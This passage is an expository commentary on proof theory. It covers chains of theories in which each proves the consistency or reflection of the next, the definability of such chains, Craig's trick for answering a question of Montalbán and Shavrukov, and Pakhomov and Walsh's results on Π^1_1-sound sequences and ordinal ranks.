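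Łełyk and Walsh's paper is inconsistent about the range of two entries in its table. The table has Π_(m−1) chains for m ≥ 1, but Theorem 3.4, on which the entries are based, assumes m ≥ 2. The wider range is correct if we count conditions that are checkable in the sense used here as Π_0, because the method of proof then gives a chain whose axioms a program can recognise. This agrees with Pakhomov and Walsh's result for 1-consistency.

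As stated, Theorem 4.3, the non-uniform negative result, rules out only Σ1 definitions, while the table and the introduction to the non-uniform version have Σ_m. Σ_m is right, because the proof starts from an arbitrary Σ_m formula and every step works at that generality. With Σ1, the theorem would add nothing to what Pakhomov and Walsh had proved. That introduction also gives the result "for each m", but this must mean m ≥ 2, because a program can list some chains for m = 0 and m = 1.

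### The case m = 2

Montalbán and Shavrukov had each asked whether a chain of 2-consistent theories becomes possible if the program that generates it can consult an oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. Such an oracle decides every Π1 sentence, because "every number has P" is true exactly when a search for a number without P never halts.

The oracle does not decide Σ2 sentences, so it does not directly evaluate G_2(n). Given a sentence "there is a u such that P(u, v) holds for every v", a program with the oracle can try u = 0, 1, 2, ... and query the oracle about each. It will find a suitable u if one exists, but otherwise it will search forever. This is why the chain above has a Σ2 definition.

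Łełyk and Walsh remove the search with a trick due to William Craig, which encodes the result of the search in the axiom. Instead of the sentence 2Con(T_(n+1)), the axioms of T_n include the conjunction of s copies of it, for every s that codes a list of suitable numbers u for all the Σ2 sentences that G_2(n) mentions. Repeating a sentence doesn't change what it implies. But to decide whether x is an axiom, one can now read s off from x and only has to check that the numbers in the list are suitable. The oracle can do this because the check consists of finitely many Π1 questions. The resulting definition by axioms is Π1, and the answer to Montalbán and Shavrukov's question is yes.

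If we ask for program numbers instead, a program that computes them with the oracle gives a Σ2 definition of the sequence, and the table excludes all Σ2 definitions in the uniform version. The definition by axioms avoids this because it only has to specify when to add the extra axiom, and it adds nothing if the guard fails. A definition by program numbers also has to specify that T_n gets the program for PA if the guard fails. The failure of G_2(n) is a Π2 condition, so the table has a Π2 chain in this row and no simpler one.

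### Sequences that no formula defines

The Procrastination Theorem requires a formula of arithmetic that defines the sequence, although its short statement does not mention this. Without such a formula, arithmetic cannot express "the rest of the sequence descends", and the theorem is false.

To see this, we use an ordering of the kind that J. Harrison studied in 1968 and that Towsner and Walsh call pseudo-well-founded. A program can compare any two of its elements. The ordering has infinite descending sequences, but no program can compute any of them, even with an oracle for arithmetical truth. For each element a, let T_a be PA with reflection for every T_b with b below a. This follows Pakhomov and Walsh's definition of iterated reflection, which does not require the ordering to be well-founded.

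Suppose that some T_a is unsound. Then one of its reflection axioms is false, so T_b proves a false sentence for some b below a. With an oracle for arithmetical truth, we can find such a b by searching. Repeating the search from b gives an infinite descending sequence computable with the oracle, but the ordering has no such sequence. So every T_a is sound. The ordering does have an infinite descending sequence a_0, a_1, a_2, ... that we cannot compute even with the oracle. The theories T_(a_0), T_(a_1), T_(a_2), ... are sound extensions of PA, and each proves the full reflection schema for the next. A program can list the axioms of any one of them, but no formula of arithmetic defines the sequence, so an agent that has to compute which theory its successor should use cannot use it.

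Pakhomov and Walsh showed that a stronger kind of soundness excludes even these sequences. They work with second-order theories that extend ACA_0, which proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA, and with Π^1_1 sentences, which have the form "for every set X of numbers, ..." followed by an arithmetical condition. There is no infinite sequence of such theories, definable or not, in which each theory has only true Π^1_1 theorems and proves that the next one does too. The proof no longer requires a formula that defines the sequence, because a set of numbers can code it. If the sentence "There is a set that codes such a sequence, starting with T_1" is true, then T_0 must be consistent with it.

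Since every descent ends, each theory of this kind has an ordinal rank, which measures how far one can descend from it. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that this rank equals the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal for theories that extend a somewhat stronger system, ACA_0^+.
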